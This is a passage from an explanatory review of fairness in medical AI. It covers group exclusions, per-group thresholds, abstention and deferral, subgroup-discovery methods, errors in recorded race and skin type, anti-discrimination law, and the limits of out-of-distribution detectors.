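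The two ethicists also worry about a patchwork of small exclusions, which in breast cancer might cover trans women and very young women as well as men. Because they would choose delay wherever nobody can reliably exclude the patients at risk, much of their disagreement with supporters of delay is over the factual question of whether patient groups, detectors or uncertainty thresholds find the patients on whom a model fails.

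### Lowering the threshold for the under-served group

In *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) would include all patients and change the threshold for the group the test works badly for. Like Vandersluis, both work at GSK.ai, the drug company's AI group, but they think selective deployment clearly sacrifices some fairness.

Abdulrahman and Trengove's main example is the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which involves no AI. It measures blood in a stool sample, and people above a cut-off usually go on to a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Women tend to have less blood in their samples than men, and at any single cut-off the test finds a smaller share of women's cancers. Abdulrahman and Trengove give the UK cut-off as 120 micrograms of blood per gram of stool (µg/g) for both sexes, which the National Screening Committee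 based on cost-effectiveness and on how many colonoscopies the health service could provide. Sweden uses 40 µg/g for women and 80 µg/g for men. Its programme finds more equal shares of men's and women's cancers, but more of its colonoscopies find nothing.

The comparison with the UK mixes two policies, because Sweden's cut-off for men is also lower than the British one. Abdulrahman and Trengove also report that nearly 25% of women whom a universal cut-off would have classed as negative had bowel cancer. This more likely means that nearly a quarter of the women whose cancers the programme found had results between 40 and 80 µg/g, because it is hard to believe that a quarter of all women with results in that range had cancer. That would still be a strong argument for the lower cut-off.

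The downside of adjusting for a group depends on why the test does badly in that group. Suppose a model's scores average 0 in healthy patients and 2 in ill patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the hospital acts on scores above 1. It then catches 84% of ill patients and falsely flags 16% of healthy ones. The table shows what it would take to catch 84% of ill patients in other groups.

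| Scores in the group | AUROC | Cut-off needed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.92 | 1.0 | 16% |
| Everyone's score is 0.5 lower | 0.92 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Only ill patients' scores are 0.5 lower | 0.86 | 0.5 | 31% |
| Ill patients average only 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.64 | 74% |

In the second row, the model ranks patients as well as before, and a new cut-off solves the problem with no drawback. In the last row, the model can barely tell ill patients from healthy ones, and levelling up means flagging three-quarters of the healthy people in the group. Women's lower blood levels would suggest the second row, but Sweden's extra negative colonoscopies suggest that bowel screening is partly like the third.

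Abdulrahman and Trengove accept extra false positives because a colonoscopy is fairly safe. They cite a randomised trial in which about 12,000 people had one, with no perforated bowels and no deaths within 30 days. In the UK, a specialist nurse also checks that each patient is fit for the procedure. Capacity is the harder limit. A health service could free up colonoscopies for women by raising the men's cut-off, but this would miss more cancers in men, and Abdulrahman and Trengove reject it as levelling down.

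They set several conditions for adjustment:

- An analysis by group must have shown that the test underdiagnoses the group.
- The people deploying it must understand what happens to patients after a false positive, which can differ between hospitals.
- The follow-up should carry little risk and offer a large gain, as in cancer screening.
- A clinician should stand between the flag and any harm.
- Somebody must keep checking the thresholds, because diseases change too. Bowel cancer, for example, is becoming more common in younger people.

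They are more cautious about adjusting by race, given medicine's history, and would do it only openly and to give a group more care. Their AI example is a commercial mammography model that marks too many suspicious areas in Black women's images. They argue that the extra marks could count as levelling up if the model had previously underdiagnosed Black women, since British screening has a second reader who can question them. But they offer no evidence of such underdiagnosis, and without it the extra false alarms are another way the model works worse for Black women.

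Adjusting the threshold for a group also requires enough data on that group. Women are half the population, so a screening programme can measure its sensitivity for them precisely, but DermAssist's validation included only one case with the darkest skin type, which is too few to choose a threshold. Levelling up therefore suits large groups that a test underdiagnoses, while Vandersluis and Savulescu mainly have in mind groups too small to measure. A hospital could sensibly level up for the large groups and withhold the AI from the small ones.

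### Giving everyone the model, with separate accuracy figures

A developer can also release one model for all patients and publish its accuracy for each group. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) analysed several medical prediction tasks and found that performance varied with patients' characteristics. They argue that subgroup analysis lets clinicians account for these differences and helps developers build better models.

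Vandersluis and Savulescu consider this a possible alternative to exclusion. It is attractive because it respects patients' and doctors' judgement, and because a mediocre tool may still be better than a long wait for a specialist. But they say the model must be accurate enough to be clinically useful for the group, and the developer must be able to measure that accuracy from sparse data.

A separate figure can change a decision. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and disease frequency *p*, the chance that a patient has the disease despite a negative result is

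$$\frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + c\,(1-p)}$$

If 6% of patients at a skin clinic have cancer and a model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, about one in 250 patients with a negative result has cancer. If the sensitivity is 70% for some group, the figure is one in 43, and a doctor might well want to look at the mole. But if cancer is much rarer in that group, at 0.5%, the figure is about one in 530, even with the lower sensitivity. A doctor who saw only the sensitivity would draw the wrong conclusion, so the label also has to include how common the disease is in each group.

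Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, are an everyday example of this policy. They can read too high in people with darker skin, which delays their care. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), suggests that hospitals teach staff about the error and require them to also check other signs of breathing trouble. This seems right, since hospitals could hardly stop using oximeters for these patients. But it depends on busy staff remembering the warning at the bedside, which is the weakness of the policy in general.

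For the smallest groups, publishing performance figures doesn't avoid the problem that led to exclusion. If the test set contains only one case from a group, developers can only report that they don't know how well the model works for that group.

### How abstention can widen the gap

The objections to delay and exclusion are mostly about values, but there is also an empirical objection to uncertainty thresholds. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in 2021 that abstention often doesn't help the worst-served group most, even though that group has the most errors to remove. They explain why on the Stanford AI Lab blog.

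Suppose a model is wrong about 45 of 900 patients in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. The hospital defers the patients whose predictions are least certain:

| | Error rate before | Deferred | Errors among the deferred | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 of 900 (5%) | 100 | 35 | 10 of 800 (1.25%) |
| Group B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 | 2 | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Everyone | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 110 | 37 | 28 of 890 (3.1%) |

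The overall error rate falls by half, but the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's rises from four to sixteen. A hospital that tracked only deferral rates would miss this change, because it defers about one patient in ten from each group.

A model can be confidently wrong about one group of patients. Jones and colleagues use the example of pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. Many X-rays that show an effusion therefore also show a drain, and a model can learn to look for the drain. It then confidently misses the effusion in patients who don't have a drain yet. An uncertainty threshold doesn't catch this error, because the model isn't uncertain. The diagnosis matters most for these patients because they haven't been treated.

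Jones and colleagues analyse this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A hospital that requires a confidence of at least $\tau$ defers every patient whose margin *m* lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The error rate among the others is

$$\frac{P(m \le -\tau)}{P(m \le -\tau) + P(m \ge \tau)}$$

They prove that for a broad family of distributions, including the bell curve, a stricter threshold steadily raises a group's accuracy if the model was initially right about at least half of the group, and steadily lowers it otherwise. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the initial accuracy. The next table gives calculated results for three groups whose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, when $\tau$ is 1.

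| Average margin | Error rate with no abstention | Error rate with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 4% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 35% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |

Abstention cuts the best-served group's error rate by nearly three-quarters and the middle group's by about a sixth, but it raises the worst-served group's. Even a medical product can have an error rate above 50% in a group defined partly by diagnosis. For example, a model that misses most untreated effusions is wrong about most patients who have one.

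The researchers tested five image and text datasets. In celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. In chest X-rays, bird photographs and online comments, it sometimes fell and never rose by more than 10 percentage points, except when the model answered so few cases that the results became erratic. In the fifth dataset, a language task, the group's accuracy rose slowly. Only the X-rays are medical, and the team had selected them to strengthen the link between drains and effusions, so the effect in an ordinary hospital may be smaller. CoDoC's more frequent deferral of women over 70 suggests that abstention can also help an under-served group.

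A wider gap isn't always unjust. In the example with groups A and B, letting the model abstain makes group A better off and group B no worse off, so refusing to allow it would be levelling down. But a hospital that sees the overall error rate fall from 6.5% to 3.1% may start trusting the model more for everybody, including the patients in group B, for whom it is still wrong one time in five.

A model can also be too uncertain about a group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. If the model abstains when it is uncertain, some people get a decision made with AI and others get one made by a clinician alone. Abstention protects the second group if clinicians do better than the model on those patients, but may disadvantage them if clinicians do worse. Someone who controls a model could also deliberately turn away chosen people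 by pretending that the model is uncertain about them.

### Proposed remedies

A hospital could give each group its own uncertainty threshold and abstain more often in the group with more errors. This works only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within that group. In group B it did not. Deferring 10 patients removed 2 errors, as many as deferring 10 at random would be expected to remove. If that pattern continued, the error rate would stay at 20% however many patients the hospital deferred. In the middle row of the bell-curve table, doubling $\tau$ to 2 lowers the error rate only to 28%, while coverage falls to 5% of the group.

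Jones and colleagues had more success with changing the model itself. Ordinary training reduces the average error. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead reduces the error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group *g* and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. When models trained this way were about equally accurate for each group without abstention, abstaining raised accuracy at roughly the same rate in each group. The method requires developers to know the relevant groups in advance and to label every training example with its group. For effusions, that means recording who had a drain, which developers would have little reason to do unless they already suspected the problem.

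*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) takes a more general approach. Sufficiency means that a given score *r* implies the same chance of disease in every group:

$$P(y \mid r, g) = P(y \mid r)$$

The paper proves that abstention improves performance in all groups when a given confidence level means the same risk of error in each. If 95% confidence means a 5% risk of error for everybody, raising the threshold removes the riskier predictions in every group. Group B does not meet this condition, because the model can be as confident there as in group A and still be wrong far more often.

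Conformal prediction also has a version for groups. The developer calibrates it separately on each group's patients so that the promised rate holds in every group. This requires at least 9 calibration patients per group for a 90% guarantee and at least 19 for 95%. With fewer, the cut-off lies beyond the highest score, and the method has to include every possible diagnosis in every set. If DermAssist had used a 90% guarantee calibrated on its one validation case with type VI skin, every patient with that skin type would have received a list of all 26 conditions. The app would have had to defer all of these patients, which would amount to excluding the group even though the guarantee held.

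Recent work suggests these remedies need much more testing. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that earlier researchers modified learning to defer to penalize unequal rates of false positives and false negatives between groups. But it finds that existing benchmarks for medical images test either fairness or cooperation between people and AI, not both together. A hospital therefore can't look up which deferral method treats groups most evenly, or how much of clinicians' time each one takes.

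*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that methods for balancing abstention usually check only broad groups, such as men and women, and miss differences between smaller ones. It also says that abstaining on low confidence affects small subgroups most. Its method abstains for a subgroup only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers. For instance, if half of 400 similar patients had the disease, neither "yes" nor "no" would fit them all.

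This avoids penalising a group simply for being small. In medicine, however, the model might keep giving results for the patients about whom least is known, because records of three patients will rarely be enough to reject anything. NICE and the FDA mostly put the burden of proof on showing that a model works instead.

Nearly all of these remedies require knowing each patient's group and having enough patients in it. Developers turned to uncertainty thresholds partly to avoid listing groups, but they need that list to make the thresholds fair. Hoche and colleagues reasonably suggest correcting a disparity when it is large, affects many patients or puts them at serious risk. When a clinic sees very few patients from the group and a correction would make the model worse overall, they suggest documenting the risk so that the clinic can restrict the model's use.

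Their own case shows that the groups needn't be demographic. They studied a model that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. Circulatory failure is defined partly by low blood pressure, but neurological patients often receive drugs that keep their blood pressure high, so the definition fits them badly and the model may be inaccurate for them.

### Withholding a tool by race, sex or age

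Vandersluis and Savulescu warn that the law in many countries may favour universal release, even where exclusion would protect patients. In the US, the main provision is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it, § 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, since May 2025 hospitals and insurers must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these traits as an input and could discriminate, and to reduce that risk.

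A hospital may violate the ban by using a model it knows to be worse for Black patients, or by denying them a useful model. The letter doesn't settle which is worse. The rule's definition of a tool includes non-automated methods, and the office gives a triage flowchart as an example, so a written policy that names race or age would probably count as a tool.

Parts of the letter support cautious exclusions. The office may consider whether a hospital used a tool as its developer intended and its regulators approved, which should help a hospital that follows the exclusions on a label. The office also treats the use of race as more suspect than the use of age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose. Its example of a bad adjustment is a formula for kidney function that gives different results for Black patients and has led to fewer of them being referred to specialists. It suggests dropping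 the formula or making sure that Black patients don't lose referrals. An adjustment that gives a group more care, as Abdulrahman and Trengove propose, should be easier to defend, though the same patients would also get more false positives.

The rule was still in force in 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the Federal Register (2026) does not list § 92.210 among them. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the remaining protections, though it is uncertain how actively. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear.

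In July 2026 HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, an older civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin. Those regulations had banned practices with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, reports that the department made the change without public consultation and with immediate effect. The change does not repeal § 92.210, but Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it may also become harder to challenge a tool over its effects alone.

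If so, American law gives hospitals an odd incentive to use uncertainty thresholds instead of written rules, even though patients and regulators can inspect a threshold less easily. A written rule that names a racial group is easy to challenge because it treats people differently on purpose, while a threshold that happens to defer the same people is harder to challenge.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 still applies, though it has no section specific to medical AI. It forbids service providers, including hospitals, from treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Age is the easiest characteristic to use in a rule for selecting patients, because a provider can justify different treatment as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and the Act's ban on age discrimination in services doesn't protect children. The Act also allows some single-sex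 services, including where a joint service would be less effective and there is too little demand from one sex to make separate services practicable. This exception seems to fit a breast cancer model for women fairly well.

Direct race discrimination, which includes discrimination by colour, has no comparable defence. A hospital that withheld a tool from dark-skinned patients would probably have to argue that a dermatologist's assessment is at least as good, so it wasn't treating them less favourably. That argument is strong for NICE's recommendation on DERM, which adds a professional's review for people with black or brown skin, but it would be weak if excluded patients spent months on a waiting list.

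Out-of-distribution detectors and uncertainty thresholds fall more naturally under indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A provider can justify such a rule by showing that it is proportionate, even when the disadvantaged group is racial. Public bodies such as NHS trusts must also have due regard to equality when they make decisions, and a trust would struggle to show that it had met this duty if it had never checked which patients its AI defers.

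## Do patient groups match the patients on whom models fail?

Researchers mostly look for model failures by comparing groups of patients defined by traits that hospitals already record. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies, of which 56% covered race or ethnicity, 52% sex or gender and 30% age. These traits are the easiest to check, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always match them.

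### Hidden subtypes

A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of case that look different and carry different risks. If nobody has labelled them separately, a model's good average performance can hide poor performance on one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave this problem its usual name, hidden stratification.

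Their best example is a model that detects pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain, and 80% had one. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worse on the patients who needed it more, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

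No written rule seems likely to help here. Excluding everyone without a drain would remove the group on which the model performs poorly, but leave only patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

A second example is a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 that ran through the neck of the thigh bone. This type made up 13% of all the fractures but, judging from the published rates, about 7 of the 12 that the model missed. A hospital can't exclude these patients in advance either, because nobody knows which type of fracture they have until someone has read the X-ray.

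Those models are old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested a mammography model and found that it missed abnormalities more often when they appeared as architectural distortion, a puckering of the breast tissue. This held after the researchers accounted for age, race and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly linked to missed abnormalities, although density affected false alarms.

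### 240 groups and 200 cases

A developer might try to find every group on which a model performs poorly by testing all combinations of the recorded traits. With 2 sexes, 4 age bands, 6 skin types and 5 imaging devices, there are 2 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 240 combinations. If 2% of 10,000 test patients have the disease, there are 200 cases, or an average of 0.83 per combination.

Even if every case were equally likely to fall into any of the 240 combinations, about 104 combinations would contain no cases, and nobody could measure the model's sensitivity there. If a combination has only one case and the model catches it, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 21% to 100%. Collecting 40 cases for every combination would take 480,000 patients, and far more in practice because patients are not spread evenly.

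Test sets can contain too few patients to measure a model's accuracy even for a group defined by a single trait. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested a model that grades narrowing of the aortic valve from heart ultrasound. Each of the data collection's three standard test sets contains between 3 and 8 scans from Black, Asian or Latino patients. Average accuracy, weighted equally across the grades of disease, was 74% for white patients, with an interval of 63% to 84%, and 63% for Black patients, with an interval of 0% to 100%. The collection has too few scans from Black patients to show whether the model is more or less accurate for them than for white patients.

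One option is to test each trait separately, which reduces the number of groups from 240 to 17 and gives about 33 cases for each skin type if cases are evenly spread. This detects a combination of traits on which the model performs poorly only if the model also performs poorly on at least one of those traits when tested alone.

Another approach is to ignore very small groups. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a statistical toolbox, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many traits are combined. This is sensible, but the smallest groups then get no result, which a careless reader could mistake for a good result.

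### Searching the data for weak groups

Software can also search for weak groups without a list of suspects. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe a method called AFISP. They tried it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care, using the records of 60,998 admissions to five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. It works like this:

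1. The user chooses traits that could define a group. Here there were 91, including age, sex, more than 80 illnesses, and how and when the patient came to hospital.
2. The software finds the part of the data, of a given size, on which the model does worst.
3. It shrinks that part until performance falls below a minimum that the user has set.
4. A second program looks for short descriptions, of up to three traits, that separate the patients in the worst part from everyone else.
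5. The software tests the model on each group described and keeps those where it is clearly below the minimum.

If *W* stands for the chosen traits and $\ell$ for the model's error on a patient, step 2 looks for the set of trait values *S* that solves

$$\max_{S}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \mid W \in S\big] \quad \text{where } P(W \in S) = \alpha$$

and $\alpha$ is the share of patients in the worst part. The AUROC was 0.986 for all patients and dropped below the minimum of 0.944 for the worst tenth. The search ended with 13 groups. The model did worst on 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, where the AUROC was 0.81. Other weak groups included patients with sepsis, acute respiratory failure or low blood oxygen, and people transferred from nursing facilities.

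None of the 13 descriptions mentions age or sex, although the software could have used both. A developer who checked only the usual demographic groups could easily have missed the problem.

Nine of the 13 groups combine two traits, which only partly supports Subbaswamy and colleagues' argument against testing traits one at a time. Six of the nine include a trait, such as sepsis, that is also on the list as a weak group by itself, so testing single traits would have revealed much of the weakness. It would probably have missed the worst group, since neither anaemia nor lung disease is on the list alone.

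Some of the gap may also arise because patients with sepsis or respiratory failure are nearly all very ill, and it is harder to rank them against one another than against people who are recovering well. But when the researchers retrained the model with more patients from the group on which it performed worst, its AUROC for that group rose, so a lack of data caused at least part of the gap.

### Groups found by chance

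Subbaswamy and colleagues compared AFISP with a search of all 34,716 groups defined by one or two traits. The search flagged 748 groups, including all 13 that AFISP had found. If the model had worked equally well in every group, testing each at the usual 5% level would still have produced about 1,736 false discoveries.

The standard defence is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which AFISP uses, ranks the groups by how unlikely each result would be by chance. With 34,716 groups, the least likely result must have a probability below 0.05/34,716, or about one in 700,000. The next must be below 0.05/34,715, and so on until one fails. This prevents most false discoveries, but a small group with a real problem will rarely pass.

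Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results. A simple safeguard is to find the groups in one half of the data and test them in the other, as *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) recommends for very large searches. If a model did poorly on a group in the first half only by chance, its results for that group will usually look normal in the second.

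Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, did split their data. They used 223,228 chest X-rays to study a model that detects an enlarged heart. Their software sorted the images into 15 groups according to the model's predictions and the visual features that a general-purpose image model extracted. The software learned the groups from about 22,000 images, and the researchers measured performance on another set of the same size.

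Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded traits. The groups differed most in whether staff had taken the X-ray from the front or the side, and whether the beam entered through the chest or the back. Tubes and other devices in the picture also distinguished the groups. Sex had a mild influence on five groups, and race or ethnicity on only one.

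The wide range makes the model's performance on the hidden groups look worse than it probably is. Because the sorting used the model's predictions, one group consists largely of images that the model called positive, which almost guarantees a high sensitivity (98%) and a low specificity (2%). This was also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images.

Several groups had no clear explanation, even in this unusually well-annotated collection. Bissoto and colleagues suggest still sending patients in these groups to a specialist. A hospital could do that, but it would lose the main advantage of a written rule, because it would need software to assign each patient to a group and nobody could tell patients why they were referred.

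Such searches can also miss failures. AFISP can't find a group that is missing from the test data. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so sorting patients by a network's internal features can miss failures caused by the equipment. Bissoto and colleagues did find such differences, perhaps because they took the features from an outside model.

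### When the record is wrong

A correct rule still fails if the hospital's records put patients in the wrong group. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked the parents of 4,333 children in Michigan about their child's race and compared the answers with the records of three health systems. Exact matches ranged from 41% to 78%. Merging the categories into five or six broad ones raised this to between 79% and 88%.

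The records erred mostly by failing to list Black children as Black. When a record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time. But the records correctly identified only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents described them as Black, depending on the health system. If a hospital used its records to give every Black patient an extra check, as many as 29% of them would not get it, and nothing would alert the staff.

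Health records are less accurate for people with more than one racial or ethnic identity. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (Cowden, Drake and colleagues, 2025) found that the records of a children's hospital system in Kansas City correctly identified only 35% of them. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a survey of 117 patients at an academic medical centre, also found errors, with the wrong race recorded for 13% of patients.

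Skin type is harder still, because somebody has to judge it. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists determined the Fitzpatrick type of 64 patients in person, using a questionnaire about how their skin reacts to the sun. Users of a labelling app then judged it from close-up photographs. Their judgements matched the dermatologists' for 56% of the photographs overall, but for only 36% of those showing type IV skin. Errors at type IV matter because the FDA's caution about DermaSensor begins at that type and NICE's extra check on DERM begins just above it.

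The Fitzpatrick scale may also be the wrong scale, since it was designed to describe skin's sensitivity to sunlight, not its colour. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma model on harmless spots and compared its scores between skin tones. The differences were clearer on the ten-shade Monk scale, and the model gave higher scores in shades 8 and 9.

Using more raters doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three people rated facial photographs of 90 hospital patients. Each rater was fairly consistent, but they often disagreed with one another. They also tended to rate patients who called themselves dark-skinned as lighter, and those who called themselves light-skinned as darker. A rule that relied on such ratings would miss some of the darkest-skinned patients, though the patients had judged themselves without a mirror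 and may also have been wrong.

### The same group at another hospital

A model can be safe for a patient group at one hospital and unsafe for the same group at another. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite the sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of electronic health records. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common. The same rule limiting it to adult inpatients would therefore have protected patients less at those hospitals.

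Equipment can have the same effect. Google's mammography AI flagged many more women when their images came from a newer machine. A rule about age or sex would not have caught this, but a rule about machines would have if its writers had tested the new one.

Staff can also use a model outside its label, and an image archive can send the wrong scans to lung software even if the instructions prohibit it. Rules are probably more reliable when the software enforces them, for instance by rejecting images from unapproved cameras.

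### Where a sharp line works

Defenders of written rules can reply that these objections don't apply to their strongest examples. The Cambridge breast cancer model excludes men, which requires only the patient's sex, a trait with two values that almost every record contains. Nobody needs to search the data to find this group. It is also easy to tell whether a mole is on someone's palm or whether a patient has already had eye surgery.

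This is a good reply, and it suggests that a written rule should name features of illness, treatment and imaging. In the chest X-ray and deterioration studies, these had more to do with the weak groups than age, sex or race did. Staff can often see them before they run the model. A hospital could, for example, refuse to run the model on X-rays taken from the side.

But the reply shows only that leaving men out is reasonable, not that the model works for all women, who are about 99% of patients with the disease.

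### Scoring similarity instead

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose dividing test patients by how closely they resemble the people the model was built on, with no named groups at all. When a model does badly at a new hospital, the average result can't show whether the model is poor or the patients are different. Their method separates the two:

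1. Train an autoencoder, a reconstruction network like those used as detectors, on patients from the original hospitals.
2. Use its reconstruction error to score how little each new patient resembles the original ones.
3. Set a cut-off that 90% of the original patients would pass, and sort the new patients into similar and dissimilar.
4. Measure the model's performance separately in each group.

The new hospital needs only the trained autoencoder, so the original patients' records can stay where they are.

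The team tested this on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart-valve replacement through a catheter. They used 10,693 patients from the five largest centres in a Dutch registry, building the model on four hospitals and testing it on the fifth, five times over. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for death, 0 for survival). A hospital's overall score is the average of its groups' scores, weighted by size:

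$$\text{Brier} = \alpha_{\text{similar}}\,B_{\text{similar}} + \alpha_{\text{dissimilar}}\,B_{\text{dissimilar}}$$

If 80% of patients have a score of 0.025 and the other 20% have 0.050, the hospital reports 0.030, which describes neither group.

At all five hospitals, the error was markedly higher among dissimilar patients. Two of the hospitals had few such patients, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues would use the model there as long as a detector withheld it from those patients. At the other three, they would adapt the model, because too many patients would otherwise get poor predictions.

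The Brier score exaggerates this contrast if dissimilar patients die more often. A model that predicts a 3% risk for every patient in a group where 3% die scores 0.029, while one that predicts 6% in a group where 6% die scores 0.056, although both are equally well calibrated. The AUROC also differed between the two groups, so different death rates are unlikely to explain all of the contrast.

A similarity score uses only a model's inputs, so it can't detect a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. Such a change may explain the results at one hospital. The researchers gave more weight to its patients who resembled those at the other four hospitals, but the model still didn't match its original performance. About 2.7% of this hospital's patients had died, compared with 3.4% elsewhere, and the reweighting raised the figure only to 2.8%. Patients with similar records may have been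 more likely to survive there.

Someone also has to choose the cut-off, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge. Similarity therefore seems better as a supplement to group labels than as a replacement.

### What would settle it for one tool

A hospital can test a written rule by counting a tool's errors on the patients the rule excludes. Suppose the tool makes 300 errors on 10,000 local patients and the rule excludes 1,000 of them. If about 30 of the errors were on those 1,000 patients, the rule does no better than excluding patients at random. If 150 were, the tool fails much more often on the excluded patients, and excluding them lowers the error rate from 3% to 1.7%. The hospital should apply the rule to its records without correcting them first, so that the test includes the effect of wrong entries.

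The next step is to search the remaining 9,000 patients for groups on whom the model performs poorly, using one half to find the groups and the other half to test them. The search should cover illness, treatment and equipment as well as demographics. The hospital should then repeat the count after a change of scanner, and a developer should repeat it at several hospitals.

The test also needs enough patients with the disease in each group that matters. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, some studies that companies submit to the FDA may have to be large enough to give precise results for subgroups, while others may only report each subgroup's result with its confidence interval. Only the first kind of study is likely to give a clear answer for small groups.

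If the search keeps finding groups that the model does poorly on and that staff can't recognise before running it, such as patients with untreated pneumothorax, a written rule isn't enough for that tool, however accurate the records are.

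## Do detectors flag the inputs that cause errors?

Developers build out-of-distribution detectors to catch patients whom no written rule covers. This works only if the detector flags unfamiliar patients and those are the patients on whom the model makes mistakes. In the pneumothorax study, the model missed many patients who had no chest drain. Ordinary chest X-rays show no drain either, so a detector would probably have passed those images as familiar. Conversely, a scan from a new machine can look very unfamiliar even when the model diagnoses it correctly.

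### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest criticism, arguing that most detectors never test whether an input comes from a different population. Distance-based detectors test whether the network's features for an input are far from those it produced in training. Output-based detectors test whether the network's outputs leave the choice among its known labels uncertain.

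Distance-based detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs because a network learns only the features that help it separate the classes in its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on photographs of dogs. The network had not needed to tell cats from dogs during training, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537.

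To find out how much of this failure is avoidable, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a simple classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector never has. The oracle used features from four networks trained on a large photograph collection, but even it couldn't fully separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They call the remaining errors irreducible error.

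Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis distance adds up differences in every direction, although only a few directions matter for each kind of unfamiliar image. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which kinds of unfamiliar images the model will receive.

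Density models have a different problem. Let $p(x)$ be how common an input is among familiar patients, $q(x)$ how common it is among unfamiliar ones, and $\pi$ the share of patients who are unfamiliar. Then

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x) + (1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

A density model estimates only $p$, the density of familiar inputs. In an example from the paper, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a density model gives them the same score and flags both or neither. But the ratio $q/p$, where $q$ is the density of unfamiliar inputs, is about 3,000 times higher at 2 than at −2. A hospital whose new laboratory machine reads too high would want to flag 2 and ignore −2.

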